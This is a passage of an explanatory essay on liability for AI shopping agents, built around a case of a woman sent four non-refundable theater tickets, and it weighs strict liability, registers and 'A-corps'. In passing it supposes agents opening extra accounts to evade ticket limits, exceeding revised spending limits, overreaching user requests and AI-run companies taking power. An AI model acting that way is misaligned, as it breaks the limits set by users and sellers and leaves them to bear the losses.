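The fairest choice depends on the cause. If the agent misread a clear request, the operator should pay, since it could have had software check the order for "two", "refundable" and "$300". If the woman had only written "get us tickets", she would have less reason to complain about getting four. If the theater hid its refund terms, it should return the money. If a thief hijacked the agent, the bank can refund her first and then seek the money from whoever's weak security let the thief in.

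If the agent opened a second account to get around the theater's ticket limit, the theater could cancel the order, and the woman might miss the show as well as lose the extra seats. She or the operator would be responsible for breaking the rule. Under article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, no one is excused from a legal duty merely because an automated system took the action.

The operator's check on the agent's spending limit has to come just before payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that corrects its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a multi-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company can only turn to the marketplace's dispute process.

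Asking the user to confirm is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Shimizu and colleagues found that people often want to be consulted. Even when an item was suitable, returnable and normally priced, 37 of 63 judgments were against letting the agent buy it without asking. But in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had mostly chosen to be asked then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. A confirmation should therefore state how the order differs from the request, as in "You asked for two refundable tickets. This order is for four with no refunds." If the screen only shows "Approve payment?", the user's click is weak evidence that they accepted the change.

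A short cancellation period would correct many errors at little cost. US airlines generally have to let people who book directly at least a week before departure either cancel within 24 hours or hold a fare for that long. Theaters could do something similar for plays weeks away. They would have to exclude shows that sell out in minutes, because scalpers could otherwise hold seats for free while they looked for buyers.

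### Rival proposals for liability

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reported in *AI Identity* (April 2026) that no jurisdiction had set up a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Ordinary contract and payment law still applies, and in the ticket case it leaves the user with most of the loss.

Some lawyers would keep it that way and treat the user as the principal. This rule is simple, and it lets sellers rely on the orders they receive. The user also has a reason to be careful, because she picks the agent, writes its instructions and benefits from its work. But she cannot inspect the agent, and few customers know which model handles their shopping or whether it would pay twice if a seller asked it to.

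Under strict liability, the operator would pay for its agents' errors even if it had not been careless. One argument for this rule is that the operator sees mistakes across millions of orders and can correct them for everyone. The cost depends on how often errors occur. If an operator earns $4 an order and each error costs $260, it breaks even at one error in 65 orders. At one in 1,000, errors cost it 26 cents an order, which it could easily absorb or pass on to users.

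The main objection is that users could cheat. A woman who had changed her mind about the play could claim she had asked for something else. An operator could defend itself with a signed record of her request, and the law could limit the operator's liability to clear departures from that record. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies may avoid using agents if they face strict liability and have no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it. Strict liability also leaves a gap when people run agents like OpenClaw on their own computers, because no company operates the service.

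Blycha and colleagues want every agent to be on an official register that links it to an identified person or company. Software would check each action against the agent's legal permissions, and the person in charge could revoke those permissions. The woman could then use the register to find out whom to claim from, and if insurance were also compulsory, there would be money to pay her. But hobbyists and small operators would have to spend time and money on registering, and the people most worth finding would have the least reason to do it.

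*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most radical proposal, a legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", that humans own and AIs run. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib worry that one task may involve many copies of an AI and several companies' models, some of which no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. An A-corp could hold money, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners without working out which copy was to blame.

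Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AIs behave better. The AIs in charge would need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would try not to lose them in lawsuits and would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. These incentives may become important if agents begin to run businesses with little human involvement. So far this is a theory about how future AIs would behave, and the article discusses the objection that AI-run companies could gradually take power from people. An A-corp would add little in the case of the two theater tickets, because the operator is already a company that the woman can sue.

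Ticket broker cases are a useful test of these proposals. Key Investment Group allegedly paid strangers to open accounts, so a rule that held the account holder responsible would often have made someone liable who had received $5. A register might have identified the right people sooner, but the brokers who settled could still have paid only a small part of their judgments. An A-corp with no money could not pay either, so the idea works only if the law also requires minimum capital or insurance.

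Large AI operators can afford to pay, unlike those brokers. Holding them strictly liable when an agent clearly departs from a recorded instruction would therefore work better for ordinary shopping errors than any bot law has worked against scalpers. An operator could offer the same protection in its terms today. The woman would get back $260 for the extra seats. If she fell ill, she would get back another $260, because she had asked for tickets she could return.
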